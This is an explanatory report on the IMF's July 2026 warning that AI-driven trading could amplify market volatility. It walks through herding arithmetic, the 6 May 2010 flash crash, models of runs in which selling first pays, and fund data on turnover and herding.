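# The IMF's July 2026 warning that AI could amplify market volatility and systemic risk

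## What the IMF said in July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Tobias Adrian, head of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that the spread of artificial intelligence through finance could make future crises "faster, more correlated, and harder to manage". The warning comes at the end of his short IMF Blog article, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), which covers AI in trading, lending, risk management and the supervision of banks and markets. Adrian thinks AI helps finance on most days by making trading cheaper, making fraud harder and helping prices absorb news sooner. He worries that on bad days the speed and interconnection behind those gains can make a shock bigger. He thinks the outcome depends on whether policymakers act early and together.

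### What kind of document it is

The IMF is an organisation of 191 member countries, best known for lending to governments in trouble. It also monitors its members' economies and the world's financial system, work it calls surveillance and compares to a regular health check on its page *What We Do*. IMF economists visit each country, usually once a year, to collect data and talk to the government and the central bank, then write a report for the IMF's Executive Board to discuss, according to the IMF's *Factual Statements*. A separate programme, in place since 1999, examines a country's financial sector in depth, and the Board discusses those findings too. The IMF covers the world as a whole in its Global Financial Stability Report, published twice a year. The surveillance mandate has been this broad only since 2012, according to *IMF surveillance* (2018), a briefing from the Bretton Woods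 Project, a group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF gives advice through surveillance, but it does not write the rules for any country's banks or stock exchanges.

The July post has less formal standing than any of these reports. It is a signed article of a little over a thousand words, and the IMF attaches a notice to its blog that the views there belong to the authors and may not be those of the institution or its Board. Adrian presents no new study or statistics, and he supports his main empirical claim, about how fast some AI-run funds trade, with a half-sentence reference to IMF analysis. The article matters because Adrian is also the IMF's Financial Counsellor and presented the stability report to journalists in April, at the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Press Briefing* (2026). The IMF lets others republish its posts with credit, and the New Zealand site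 interest.co.nz ran the full text as Adrian's *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*.

Adrian sets out three priorities for central banks and financial supervisors, the public bodies that check whether banks, funds and exchanges are sound. He says they should strengthen oversight of AI in trading, lending and their own work. They should find out who uses which AI, which suppliers everyone depends on, and where similar trading strategies could make prices move together. They should also cooperate more closely across borders on cyber defence and on keeping essential systems running.

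### Trading and lending

The post starts with markets, where machine-learning models generate trading signals at high speed and generative AI reads company filings, earnings calls and economic news as they appear. "AI" here covers several kinds of tool. A machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from past data, often from examples whose outcome is already known. Banks use such models to block a card after an unusual purchase abroad, for example. Generative AI produces text, code or other material, using very large models that a few specialised firms train and many others adapt. A typical use is summarising an hour-long earnings call in a paragraph. An agentic system works towards a goal it is given over many steps, choosing its own tools and adjusting to results with little or no human approval. If told to cut a fund's exposure to oil, it might look up the holdings, pick the shares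 to sell and place the orders.

These definitions largely follow the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). In the July post, Adrian discusses machine learning and generative AI but does not use the word "agentic". Three weeks earlier, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Adrian devoted a passage of *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) to agentic trading.

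Adrian sees several benefits from AI in normal conditions. Software that decides how and when to place an order can improve liquidity, which is how easily people can buy or sell an asset in quantity without moving its price much. It can also lower transaction costs, such as the gap between buying and selling prices, and speed up price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with what people know. In consumer and small-business lending, AI helps banks detect fraud and lets them judge borrowers on a wider range of data.

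Adrian argues that the features that produced these gains can harm the market under stress, because AI makes it faster and its parts more closely connected. Some AI-driven funds, which use AI to choose and adjust their holdings, change them much faster than traditional funds do. If many models respond to similar signals, volatility rises, meaning that prices move up and down more over a given period. Adrian attributes this to herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time. He acknowledges that herding is not new but thinks AI can change how it unfolds.

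Adrian applies this to flash crashes, in which prices fall very steeply within minutes and often recover quickly. He suggests that future flash crashes may come less from faulty code than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information.

On an ordinary day, a fund selling a large block of shares can use software to split the order into small pieces, find a buyer for each and get a better price than a hurried human would. But if two hundred funds run similar software and the same bad news reaches them all in the same second, few buyers are left and the price drops, even though no program has malfunctioned. Supervisors worry more about systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer do its job for the economy.

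Adrian describes AI's effect on markets so far as "evolutionary rather than disruptive", although he sees large investment banks, asset managers and hedge funds adopting it increasingly quickly. He does not claim that AI has already amplified volatility or name a past crash that it caused, and his passage on stress repeatedly uses "can" and "may". His warning is therefore a forecast of how AI could affect markets. It holds only if AI-run funds trade faster, react alike and control enough money for that to matter.

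He adds that when markets are in turmoil, even a sophisticated firm may be unable to explain its own AI's trades. Supervisors, looking in from outside, will find it even harder to spot a danger building up or to work out afterwards what went wrong.

Adrian's July post has oddly little on lending compared with trading, although the two share a heading and the first of the three priorities is stronger oversight of both. Only one sentence is specifically about credit, and it covers only benefits, namely fraud detection and better data. When Adrian discusses stress, he writes that "those same features" can have an amplifying effect, which might apply to lending too, but his examples of funds, herding and flash crashes all come from trading. The post doesn't explain why AI in lending needs oversight. Adrian gave a reason at Sintra, where he said that nobody yet knows how these lending models will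 perform when defaults rise.

### Infrastructure, supervision and cyberattacks

Adrian says banks may use AI to run back-office work continuously when it once took days. Exchanges, payment systems and clearinghouses (firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the trade) may use it to watch for anomalies as volumes grow. The main risk he sees here is that many of these applications, however capable the AI is, depend on the same few suppliers of cloud computing, data or models. A technical fault, a cyberattack or a geopolitical dispute at one supplier could therefore hit many institutions at once. Individual banks may not notice the problem, because each bank's own contract may look sensible. Adrian adds that regulators would deepen this dependence if they favoured a short list of approved suppliers or nudged firms towards similar tools.

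Adrian also discusses how supervisors use AI in SupTech, the technology they use to oversee firms and markets. He says authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan use machine learning to find anomalies in securities and derivatives data. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada use language-processing software on supervisory reports and consumer complaints. He sees gains in speed and coverage, but also two weaknesses. Specialists who understand the systems are scarce, especially in emerging markets, and supervisors take on model risk, the risk of loss because a model is wrong or someone uses it where it does not apply. Adrian endorses the rule, adopted by several authorities, that AI should add to a supervisor's judgment and not replace it.

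Adrian discusses cyber threats last. Generative AI makes phishing messages more convincing and lets fraudsters adapt their schemes as they go. It also shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, which leaves banks less time to respond. Adrian concludes that cyber resilience has become "a macro-financial concern", one for economic policymakers as well as banks' IT departments. Defenders can use generative AI too. He cites a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks. Most of the central banks surveyed were adopting generative AI for threat detection or planned to.

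The July post is easy to confuse with an October post on the same IMF blog, which warns about the price of AI companies. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote that disappointing AI profits could set off a fall in the shares tied to the industry. They also worried about the borrowing behind the boom. They counted 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms finance one another, with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt given in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. These risks would exist even if no trader used AI. Both posts raise concerns about cyberattacks, but evidence of an AI bubble does not support Adrian's July claim that AI-run trading amplifies shocks, because that claim does not depend on how AI companies are priced.

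### How widely financial firms use AI

Adrian calls AI deeply embedded in trading and gives no numbers. The broadest recent ones come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, along with regulators and AI suppliers. The IMF was one of its partners. Of the firms, 81% were at least piloting AI, but only 14% had reached the stage at which it transforms their strategy. The shares vary with the kind of AI and the job it does:

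| What firms use | Share of firms at pilot stage or beyond |
|---|---|
| Classical machine learning | 75% |
| Generative AI | 71% |
| Agentic AI | 52% |
| AI for fraud detection | 57% |
| AI for credit risk and underwriting | 54% |
| AI for trading and portfolio decisions | 42% of traditional institutions, 40% of fintechs |

Pilots can be small, and only 23% of firms had taken agentic AI past that stage. The Cambridge researchers found that most uses other than software development and fraud detection, including trading, were still mainly in pilot or development. Firms also used AI less often for trading than for customer service or office work. This fits Adrian's "evolutionary" better than "deeply embedded". However, firms volunteered and described themselves, so the sample probably favours those keen on AI, and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees. The survey could easily miss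 what a few very large trading firms are doing.

Estimates of AI use in British finance differ widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. In a government survey from early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the figure was 21% among finance and real-estate firms and 16% across the economy. Much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from the mix of firms, since larger firms across the economy adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank and the Authority opened a new round in 2026 that included questions on agentic AI and accepted responses until 31 July.

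The danger Adrian describes depends on how much money AI moves, and a count of firms gives little idea of that. Ten big funds with similar models could disrupt a market that a thousand small lenders with chatbots would not affect.

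## How many AI traders reacting alike can deepen a fall

In the July post, Adrian describes the market mechanism in a single sentence, writing that swings grow when many models respond to similar signals. Several things have to happen in sequence before larger swings become a crash, and most of them can happen without AI.

### From a headline to a falling price

Suppose a large bank announces an unexpected loss. Within a second or two, trading firms' software turns the announcement into a signal, a numerical estimate of whether a share will rise or fall. Firms that buy the same news feed and train similar models on the same price history tend to get similar signals, so their software sends sell orders at about the same time.

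Many of the buyers are market makers, firms that earn the difference between the price at which they buy and the slightly higher price at which they sell. A market maker does not want to own the bank's shares for long. If it has bought several batches in a row and the price is still falling, it will offer less, offer to buy fewer shares or stop buying altogether. The next seller gets a worse price, which enters the models as new data. Trend-following models respond to the fall by selling, and some funds have to sell because their losses have reached a preset limit, which starts the cycle again.

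The chain can break at any point. Some models buy what has become cheap, and a pension fund that plans to hold shares for twenty years may welcome the lower prices. A human can also hold back an order. Chapter 3 of the IMF's October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, on AI in capital markets, drew partly on detailed answers from 27 firms and other organisations. IMF staff found little sign of sophisticated AI making trades on its own. Firms more often fed its output into an existing system, where a human trader might make the final decision. That evidence is two years old, though, and a person who only approves a strategy in advance does not slow down the orders it later generates.

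The calculations below use invented figures, none of them from the IMF, to show how much correlation, speed and feedback could matter.

### Correlation, speed and feedback

In a simple model, N funds each place one order, sometimes to buy and sometimes to sell, with a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The correlation between any two funds' orders is r, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the funds' combined net order is the sum of s² for each fund and r·s² for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of funds. The square root of that variance, s√(N(1+(N−1)r)), is the typical size of the combined net order.

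If the orders are unrelated, most of them cancel out, because one fund is buying while another sells. Even a weak correlation spoils this:

| Correlation r | Net order of 100 funds, $1m each | Net order of 400 funds, $0.25m each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $5m |
| 0.02 | $17m | $15m |
| 0.1 | $33m | $32m |
| 0.5 | $71m | $71m |
| 1 | $100m | $100m |

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss between two funds, because one fund's orders account for only 1% of the variation in the other's, yet across 100 funds it more than triples the net order. The last column shows the same money split among four times as many funds. That halves the net order if they trade independently but barely changes it if r is 0.1 or more, so having many competing funds does not by itself make a market safe.

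Adrian concedes that well-governed AI could, over time, make decision-making more diverse. If better tools led funds to different strategies and cut r from 0.5 to 0.1, the typical net order would, by the same arithmetic, fall by more than half. But IMF staff think this diversity might not last through a bad shock. Their 2024 chapter says AI may well produce more varied strategies in normal times, as models find new opportunities, but that the models could all move into safe assets together in a shock. In that case, supervisors who measured r in normal times would underestimate how high it would be in a crisis.

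The formula leaves that out because it has a single fixed r. It also assumes that funds are equally likely to buy and sell. After truly bad news, the average fund wants to sell. If 100 funds each sell $0.3m more on average, that adds $30m of sales, however independent the funds are otherwise. The formula also omits the buyers who would take the other side, so it gives the amount the funds sell but not how far the price moves.

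How far the price falls depends partly on how quickly funds sell. Suppose buyers can absorb $1m of shares a minute without much change in price. A US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so funds that sell $100m over the day sell about $0.26m a minute and barely move the price. If they try to sell the same $100m in five minutes, buyers can absorb only $5m at close to the current price, and the funds must wait to sell the other $95m or find new buyers at lower prices.

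A lower price draws in bargain hunters, and AI can help them arrive sooner, but this argument treats buyers' capacity as fixed. Speed is dangerous only if it helps sellers more than it helps buyers. Adrian doesn't argue that it does, but it's plausible, because a fund can decide to sell in a millisecond, while a pension fund's investment committee may need a week to decide to buy.

Feedback can enlarge a fall even when nobody trades quickly. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 2%, and each fall prompts selling that causes a further fall b times as large. If b is 0.5, the 2% fall leads to another 1%, then 0.5%, and so on. The total fall is 2%(1 + b + b² + …), or 2%/(1−b), which is 4%. It is 10% if b is 0.8 and 20% if b is 0.9. A modest increase in b therefore adds much more to the total fall when b is already high. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

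Real falls have a limit because funds run out of shares to sell and someone eventually decides the price is absurdly low. The formula keeps b constant, so it leaves out both of these limits, as well as the possibility that b rises as market makers leave. It also has no time scale, so the 10% could take a minute or a month. Correlated selling and hurried selling would both tend to raise b, since each round of orders would move the price further.

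This kind of feedback is older than machine learning. *On AI and Financial Stability*, a 2024 Money and Banking commentary, traces the US stock market crash of October 1987 to portfolio insurance, an automated strategy that limited an investor's losses by selling more as the market fell. So many investors used it that each fall triggered sales that pushed prices down further.

### When algorithms stop trading

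Trading programs can also deepen a fall by ceasing to buy. Algorithms account for about 70% of share trading in the United States and more than half of futures trading, according to the IMF's 2024 chapter. Most of these programs are much simpler than the AI described in the July post. If many of them stop trading at once, the market loses a large part of its liquidity.

Firms deliberately program their trading strategies to cut risk or shut down when losses, trading volume or holdings reach a set limit. They do this because a trading model learns from past prices and hasn't been tested on price moves unlike any in its data. The model may still be right in those conditions, but the firm has no way of knowing, and a fast program can lose a great deal of money before anyone reads the first alert. Of 15 energy traders in a Dutch survey cited in the chapter, 14 capped the positions their algorithms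 could build up and 13 set limits on price.

Any one firm is right to do this, but a sharp fall trips many firms' limits together. Their programs stop buying, and the lack of buyers pushes the price down further, which trips the limits of firms that were still buying. Market participants told IMF staff that AI-driven strategies operate under the same kinds of limits, especially for times when regular price patterns break down.

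The staff also looked for signs of this withdrawal in US share-trading data. High-frequency traders, firms that trade in fractions of a second, constantly cancel and replace their orders, so a fall in cancellations may mean that they are less active. When expected volatility rose, cancellations fell, and hidden orders, which big institutions use to avoid moving a thin market, became more common. Both patterns are consistent with liquidity falling under stress, but the evidence is indirect. The staff measured cancellations relative to completed trades, and that ratio would also fall if people traded more.

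The 2024 chapter includes a favourable scenario in which AI-driven programs cope with a wider range of conditions than older ones, withdraw less under stress and make flash crashes less likely. This is plausible for moderately unusual days, because a model trained on more data is more likely to have seen similar conditions. It is less plausible for a once-in-a-generation shock, because the data contain few examples. Firms also stop trading for financial reasons as much as technical ones. A better model might predict a further fall in prices sooner, which would give a market maker good reason to withdraw.

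IMF staff examined 235 US stocks from 2007 to 2024 and found that sudden jumps in individual share prices had become less frequent. Such jumps were more common when liquidity was poor, so the staff think algorithmic trading may have helped by improving liquidity. But the finding covers only jumps that the wider market did not share, whereas Adrian worries about days when everything falls together.

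### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Shares recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators later reconstructed the trading in detail, so the episode is a good test of Adrian's contrast between coding errors and parallel reactions.

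Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited summary. The day had begun badly, with investors worried about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. the money waiting to buy E-Mini contracts, heavily traded futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

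The group used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and resold many of them a few minutes later. This trading, which the program had partly caused, raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-Mini fell by about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

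Over the next fifteen seconds, high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves, trading more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Despite this heavy volume, the value of waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb.

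A second crisis hit individual shares. Large price moves had automatically paused many firms' trading systems, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the data were wrong and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms left the market. Others went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids of a penny, which market makers had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected to honour.

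SEC chair Schapiro (2010) told senators in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that, by the final count, 326 securities had fallen more than 60% and exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nearly 70% of the cancelled trades were in exchange-traded funds. These funds trade like shares, and their prices stay sensible only while professional traders keep comparing them with the assets the funds hold.

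The selling program did what its user had instructed, so this doesn't look much like a coding error. But the instruction ignored price, which made it a poor one for an afternoon when traders were nervous. In a similar operation earlier, the same group had used several programs and some manual trading, and had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes, a real case close to the speed calculation above.

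The big order was not enough by itself to cause the fall, either. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by all longer-term sellers. It kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly, so the market could evidently absorb the orders once buyers had returned. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) also found no single culprit and noted that liquidity was drying up before the sale began.

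The official findings indicate that the 2010 crash was mostly a parallel reaction, which Adrian presented sixteen years later as the likely form of future crashes. But the programs involved used different strategies. The fund group's program responded to volume, high-frequency traders tried to keep their holdings small, and other firms' systems responded to the size of the price move. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes how unrelated algorithms in different parts of the market can cascade into a systemic event. This weakens the argument that diversity will protect markets, because strategies that differ on ordinary days can all push prices down once they react to the same fall.

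Kirilenko and his colleagues used records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tend to beat slower traders to the last contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves. On a calm day this only brings a small price change forward by a few milliseconds, but during heavy selling it uses up the remaining buyers faster. According to the slides for *The Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders followed the same pattern on 6 May as on the three days before.

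This is good evidence for Adrian's broader claim about calm and stressed markets, although it concerns the trading software of 2010. The researchers also suspected a slower effect. If fast traders raise market makers' costs, market makers will hold smaller inventories and have less room to absorb a large sale. The researchers could not measure this added cost because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

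A flash crash is far from being a systemic crisis. The main indexes finished the day about 3% down, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little to stop markets from working. Schapiro described the fall as less steep and less persistent than that of October 1987, when trading was slower and relied less on technology, though she also reported that individual investors had pulled back from shares since May. Fast trading can evidently shorten a recovery as well as a fall, at least when nothing has happened to the companies themselves.

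### Why it pays to sell first

Prices may not recover if investors have good reason to fear being the last to sell. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2025) examine this kind of crisis, in which banks and funds must decide whether to keep an asset or rush to sell it. They start from the fact that the first to sell gets the best price. Those who wait get less, and may fail if they have borrowed heavily. Software that decides and trades in seconds can therefore shorten a crisis that once took days to minutes.

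Suppose two funds hold equal blocks of the same bond, which will be worth 100 if neither sells. Buyers will pay 98 for the first block and 88 for the second, and a fund that waits while the other sells will have to accept 88. If a fund expects the other to wait, it should wait too, since 100 beats 98. If it expects the other to sell, it should also sell, because with an equal chance of being first it gets 93 on average, compared with 88 for waiting. Both outcomes are stable, so the funds can end up selling merely because each expects the other to. In a rush, the faster fund will almost certainly get 98, so each has a reason to pay for speed that neither would need if both held.

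Danielsson and Uthemann use a more general version called a global game, in which each investor gets an imperfect signal of how bad conditions are and has to guess what the others have concluded. They think AI's speed strengthens the motive to get out before others, and that AI also makes the signals more precise. When signals are vague, some investors panic early and others stay too long, so selling builds up gradually. More precise signals lead nearly everybody to switch from holding to selling at once, which makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

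Finally, shared sources of information make it easier for investors to predict what others will do. This helps when everyone expects calm, but it also makes a coordinated run more likely, because each investor can be fairly confident that the rest are about to leave.

A run can happen even when the AI models are correct, because selling is the sensible choice for anyone who expects others to sell. In the correlation example, by contrast, funds might sell together because their models share a mistake, and better models would then help. Better information does count against the pessimistic reading, because investors who know that a bank is sound are less likely to run from it on a rumour. The likely result is fewer false alarms but less warning before a real run.

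This is theory, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI acts on existing weaknesses, such as excessive borrowing, rather than being a new cause of crises. They trace these weaknesses back to the first modern crisis in 1763. The shift from days to minutes is also limited by how quickly assets can be sold. An investor can sell shares in a large company in a minute, but not a portfolio of private loans.

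### Less liquid markets

That limit may be moving. At Sintra, Adrian worried that the speed and automation of liquid markets could spread to assets that are harder to trade. Models already drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and the newest government bonds. Generative AI makes trading strategies quicker to write and test, so firms can introduce them sooner and withdraw them sooner if they perform poorly.

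Corporate bonds have been hard for programs to price because a company may have dozens of them, each with its own maturity and a long legal contract, while it usually has only one main kind of share. IMF staff explained in the 2024 chapter that generative AI can process those contracts and help standardise risk analysis, which makes the bonds easier to price. Generative AI also lowers the cost of writing trading software for markets that have had little of it.

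Many of these assets trade over the counter, with buyers and sellers dealing directly or through a bank instead of on one exchange. In 2010 a halt on a single exchange interrupted the fall in the E-Mini, but over-the-counter markets have no single place where all trading can be stopped. Adrian said that circuit breakers, which halt trading after large price moves, and kill switches, which shut down a program, may work less well there. These markets also have fewer buyers. If they can absorb $1m an hour instead of $1m a minute, selling $100m takes about 15 trading days. The inconvenience of selling currently holds people back, and automation could make selling easier before it brings in enough new buyers.

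AI could also bring in buyers. According to Money and Banking, it should make markets with thousands of very different instruments more liquid, which would eventually give trading firms a bigger cushion against shocks. Evidence from the US Treasury market suggests that AI could improve liquidity overall and still deepen some falls. Research cited in the IMF's 2024 chapter found that electronic trading greatly improved liquidity there, but may also have led to rare and extreme episodes in which it disappeared. Treasuries are among the easiest assets in the world to sell, so a similar episode in corporate bonds would start with much less liquidity. The firms and experts whom IMF staff consulted in 2024 expected AI to spread first in shares and derivatives, and later in bonds and currencies.

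## What data on AI-run funds show

One claim in the July post can be tested with fund data. Citing an unnamed "IMF analysis," Adrian says that some AI-based funds rebalance (change their holdings) much faster than traditional strategies, and that this amplifies price swings.

The closest published match comes from the IMF's 2024 chapter on AI in capital markets and is 21 months older than the post. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarised the chapter for the IMF Blog. It is unclear whether the IMF has newer figures. *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* (葛, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main short-term risks from the IMF's October 2026 stability report, and AI-run funds are not among them. The numbers below are therefore evidence about 2024 and earlier.

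### How fast AI-driven funds trade

IMF staff compared portfolio turnover, the share of a fund's holdings replaced in a year, across AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs), passive ETFs that track an index, and other active ETFs. The data cover the financial years 2019 to 2023. Turnover was far higher in AI-driven ETFs and rising, while in the other two groups it was flat or slightly down. Abbas and colleagues estimate that AI-driven ETFs replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share ETF did so much less than once a year.

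A $100m fund that replaces all its holdings every month sells nearly $5m of shares on an average trading day, while one that replaces half its holdings in a year sells about $0.2m. The faster fund is still slow compared with the high-frequency traders of 2010, who resold futures contracts within minutes. After his claim about rebalancing, Adrian turns to flash crashes. Annual turnover is very little help in assessing those, because a fund could reach the same figure by trading a little every day or by replacing everything on one afternoon a month.

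Turnover figures don't show the direction of trades, so high turnover doesn't necessarily mean herding. If two funds each replace all their holdings every month, and one always buys what the other sells, both have very high turnover but their combined net order is zero.

AI-driven ETFs were also tiny, together holding less than $1bn in 2024, or no more than about 0.003% of the value of the US stock market. If they had all replaced their entire holdings once a month, they would have sold less than $50m of shares a day in total. The fund group whose large sell order preceded the 2010 flash crash sold more than 80 times that amount in 20 minutes.

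The staff plotted the monthly turnover of three AI-driven ETFs from January to June 2020 and found that it rose in March, when the pandemic hit markets. They called this some evidence that AI-driven trading is procyclical, meaning that it strengthens whatever the market is already doing. Abbas and colleagues saw in it the potential for more "herd-like selling". That is a lot to infer from three funds. Turnover rises when a fund sells into a falling market, but also when it swaps airline shares for supermarket shares or spends its cash on bargains. The chart has no ordinary funds for comparison, and many human investors also traded more than usual that month.

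AI doesn't always make a fund trade more. In a footnote, the IMF staff cite a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, which found that mutual funds using AI did not beat the market but did beat similar funds with human managers, partly because they had lower turnover. Perhaps the ETFs in the IMF's sample traded so much because of the strategies their managers chose, and AI would trade as little as a human manager if it followed the same patient strategy.

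Adrian's statement that "some" AI-based funds rebalance much faster is therefore well supported, at least for a small group of ETFs up to 2023. His point about amplified swings needs evidence about which assets the funds buy and sell at the same time.

### Signs of AI in market prices

AI's influence could show up in prices even if traders don't disclose that they use it. IMF staff looked for it in how the S&P 500 index moved after the US Federal Reserve released the minutes of its interest-rate meetings, a long and complicated document that software can read much faster than people can. They measured the index's move in the first 45 seconds after each release as a proportion of its move after 15 minutes. The earliest moves had little to do with the later ones before 2017, but since then they have tended to go in the same direction.

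The staff used only releases after which the index moved more than 0.2% within 15 minutes, which left 15 releases before the dividing line and 15 after it. With samples this small, chance can affect the result. Even if the first move were no better than a coin toss, it would point the right way in at least 11 of 15 cases about 6% of the time.

The choice of 2017 is also questionable. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out that year. But ChatGPT wasn't released until late 2022, and few trading firms were probably using a large language model to read Fed minutes in 2018. Faster conventional software or minutes that were easier to interpret could explain the change.

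Even if AI was responsible, this would usually be good for markets. A price that moves in the right direction sooner is an example of price discovery, which Adrian lists among AI's benefits. An overshoot, in which the index fell too far in the first few seconds and then recovered, would be much closer to what he fears.

The staff's study of 235 US stocks found fewer sudden price jumps since 2007, which is also fairly reassuring, but the method limits what the study can reveal. The IMF's *Online Annex 3.1. Identifying Idiosyncratic Jumps in Stock Returns* explains that the staff divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and counted any price move above a certain threshold as a jump. Jumps made up about 0.9% of moves in 2007 and 0.5% in 2024. A US trading day has 78 such intervals, so the average stock went from roughly seven jumps every ten trading days to four. These totals include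 jumps that the whole market shared as well as those confined to one stock.

However, the threshold rises with the day's volatility, so a move that counts as a jump on a quiet day may not count on a volatile one. On 12 March 2020, which some call Black Thursday, the method detects only two jumps in the largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500. Markets can therefore have fewer jumps without being calmer. A crash that reverses within five minutes also might not appear in the data.

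By contrast, the staff's data on cancelled and hidden orders hinted at thinner liquidity under stress. Both findings can be true, because a market can work more smoothly on most days and still have fewer willing buyers on the worst ones. Adrian warns about this pattern, but neither dataset separates AI from the simpler trading programs that were already common in 2007. In 2024, the staff concluded that AI's risks to financial stability appeared contained for the time being.

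### Whether AI-driven funds trade alike

Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, in effect the city's central bank, tested for herding more directly in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*. They looked at whether funds that use AI buy and sell the same assets in the same month, and whether they sell together when markets are under stress.

To find funds run by AI, the researchers searched the prospectuses of 87,090 funds that invest in shares, in 28 languages, for terms such as "machine learning" and "sentiment analysis". This left 16,529 funds, but many of them only invested in AI companies or employed a manager with a degree in AI. The researchers then used ChatGPT to determine from each prospectus whether the fund used AI to make investment decisions. They checked the answers with a second model, Claude, and settled disagreements by hand. They estimated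 ChatGPT's error rate at about 1%.

They ended up with 4,827 AI-driven funds. They could match 2,698 of these with 2,374 other funds that had started in the same year, had the same investment focus and were close in size. They then tracked the monthly holdings of both groups from January 2022 to June 2024, which gave them more than 41 million observations. Leaving out the adjustments for each fund's size, age, past return and other fixed differences, they estimated

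change in a fund's holding = (β₁ + β₂ × AI) × change in the other funds' total holding,

where AI is 1 for an AI-driven fund and 0 otherwise, and "the other funds" are those in the same group. Changes are in logarithms, which makes them close to percentages when they are small. A positive β₂ means that AI-driven funds move together more than ordinary funds do.

β₁ came out at 0.14 and β₂ at 0.04. When the other ordinary funds together held 1% more of an asset, an ordinary fund held about 0.14% more, and the figure for AI-driven funds was 0.18%. The gap was widest in derivatives, at 0.12 against 0.20. For risky assets such as shares and corporate bonds it was only 0.23 against 0.26, so nearly all of the common movement there existed without AI. (These numbers are not the correlation r in the earlier arithmetic, which compared two funds with each other instead of one fund with a whole group.)

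Leung and colleagues also grouped the funds by how they used AI, with some funds in several groups. Of the funds, 88% used AI to predict what assets were worth, often to find cheap ones, and 15% used it to gauge market sentiment from text, often to help follow a trend. Funds that used AI in similar ways tended to make similar trades, while those that used it differently tended to make unrelated or opposite ones. The coefficient was 0.20 among funds that predicted values and 0.13 among those that gauged sentiment. When funds that did not use AI for sentiment bought an asset, those that did tended to sell it, with a coefficient of −0.11.

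This matters most when markets fall. The researchers defined a month as stressed if the VIX, an index of the volatility that options traders expect in US shares, was unusually high. They repeated the exercise with two other measures of financial stress, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and one from the US Office of Financial Research (OFR). The approximate change in holdings of risky assets in stressed months was:

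| Funds | VIX | St. Louis Fed measure | OFR measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −2% | +8% | +1% |
| AI predicts asset values | +2% | +9% | +6% |
| AI reads market sentiment | −11% | −11% | −11% |

The largest group of AI-driven funds bought risky assets during market stress, which would tend to soften a fall in prices. Sentiment-reading funds sold about a tenth of their risky assets, and this result holds for all three measures of stress. The evidence that they moved the money into cash-like assets is weaker, since it appears only when stress is measured by the VIX.

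Whether AI-driven funds steady the market overall depends on how much weight each group gets. If each group's response on the VIX measure is weighted by its number of funds, the buying and selling roughly cancel out. But sentiment-reading funds account for a bigger share of the recorded holdings, so weighting by holdings gives a cut of about 2%, the same as for funds without AI. By this rough calculation, AI-driven funds as a whole were no more likely than the others to dump risky assets.

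This is the best evidence here on whether real AI-driven funds herd, and it supports only part of Adrian's claim. The funds traded modestly more alike, but most didn't sell together under stress.

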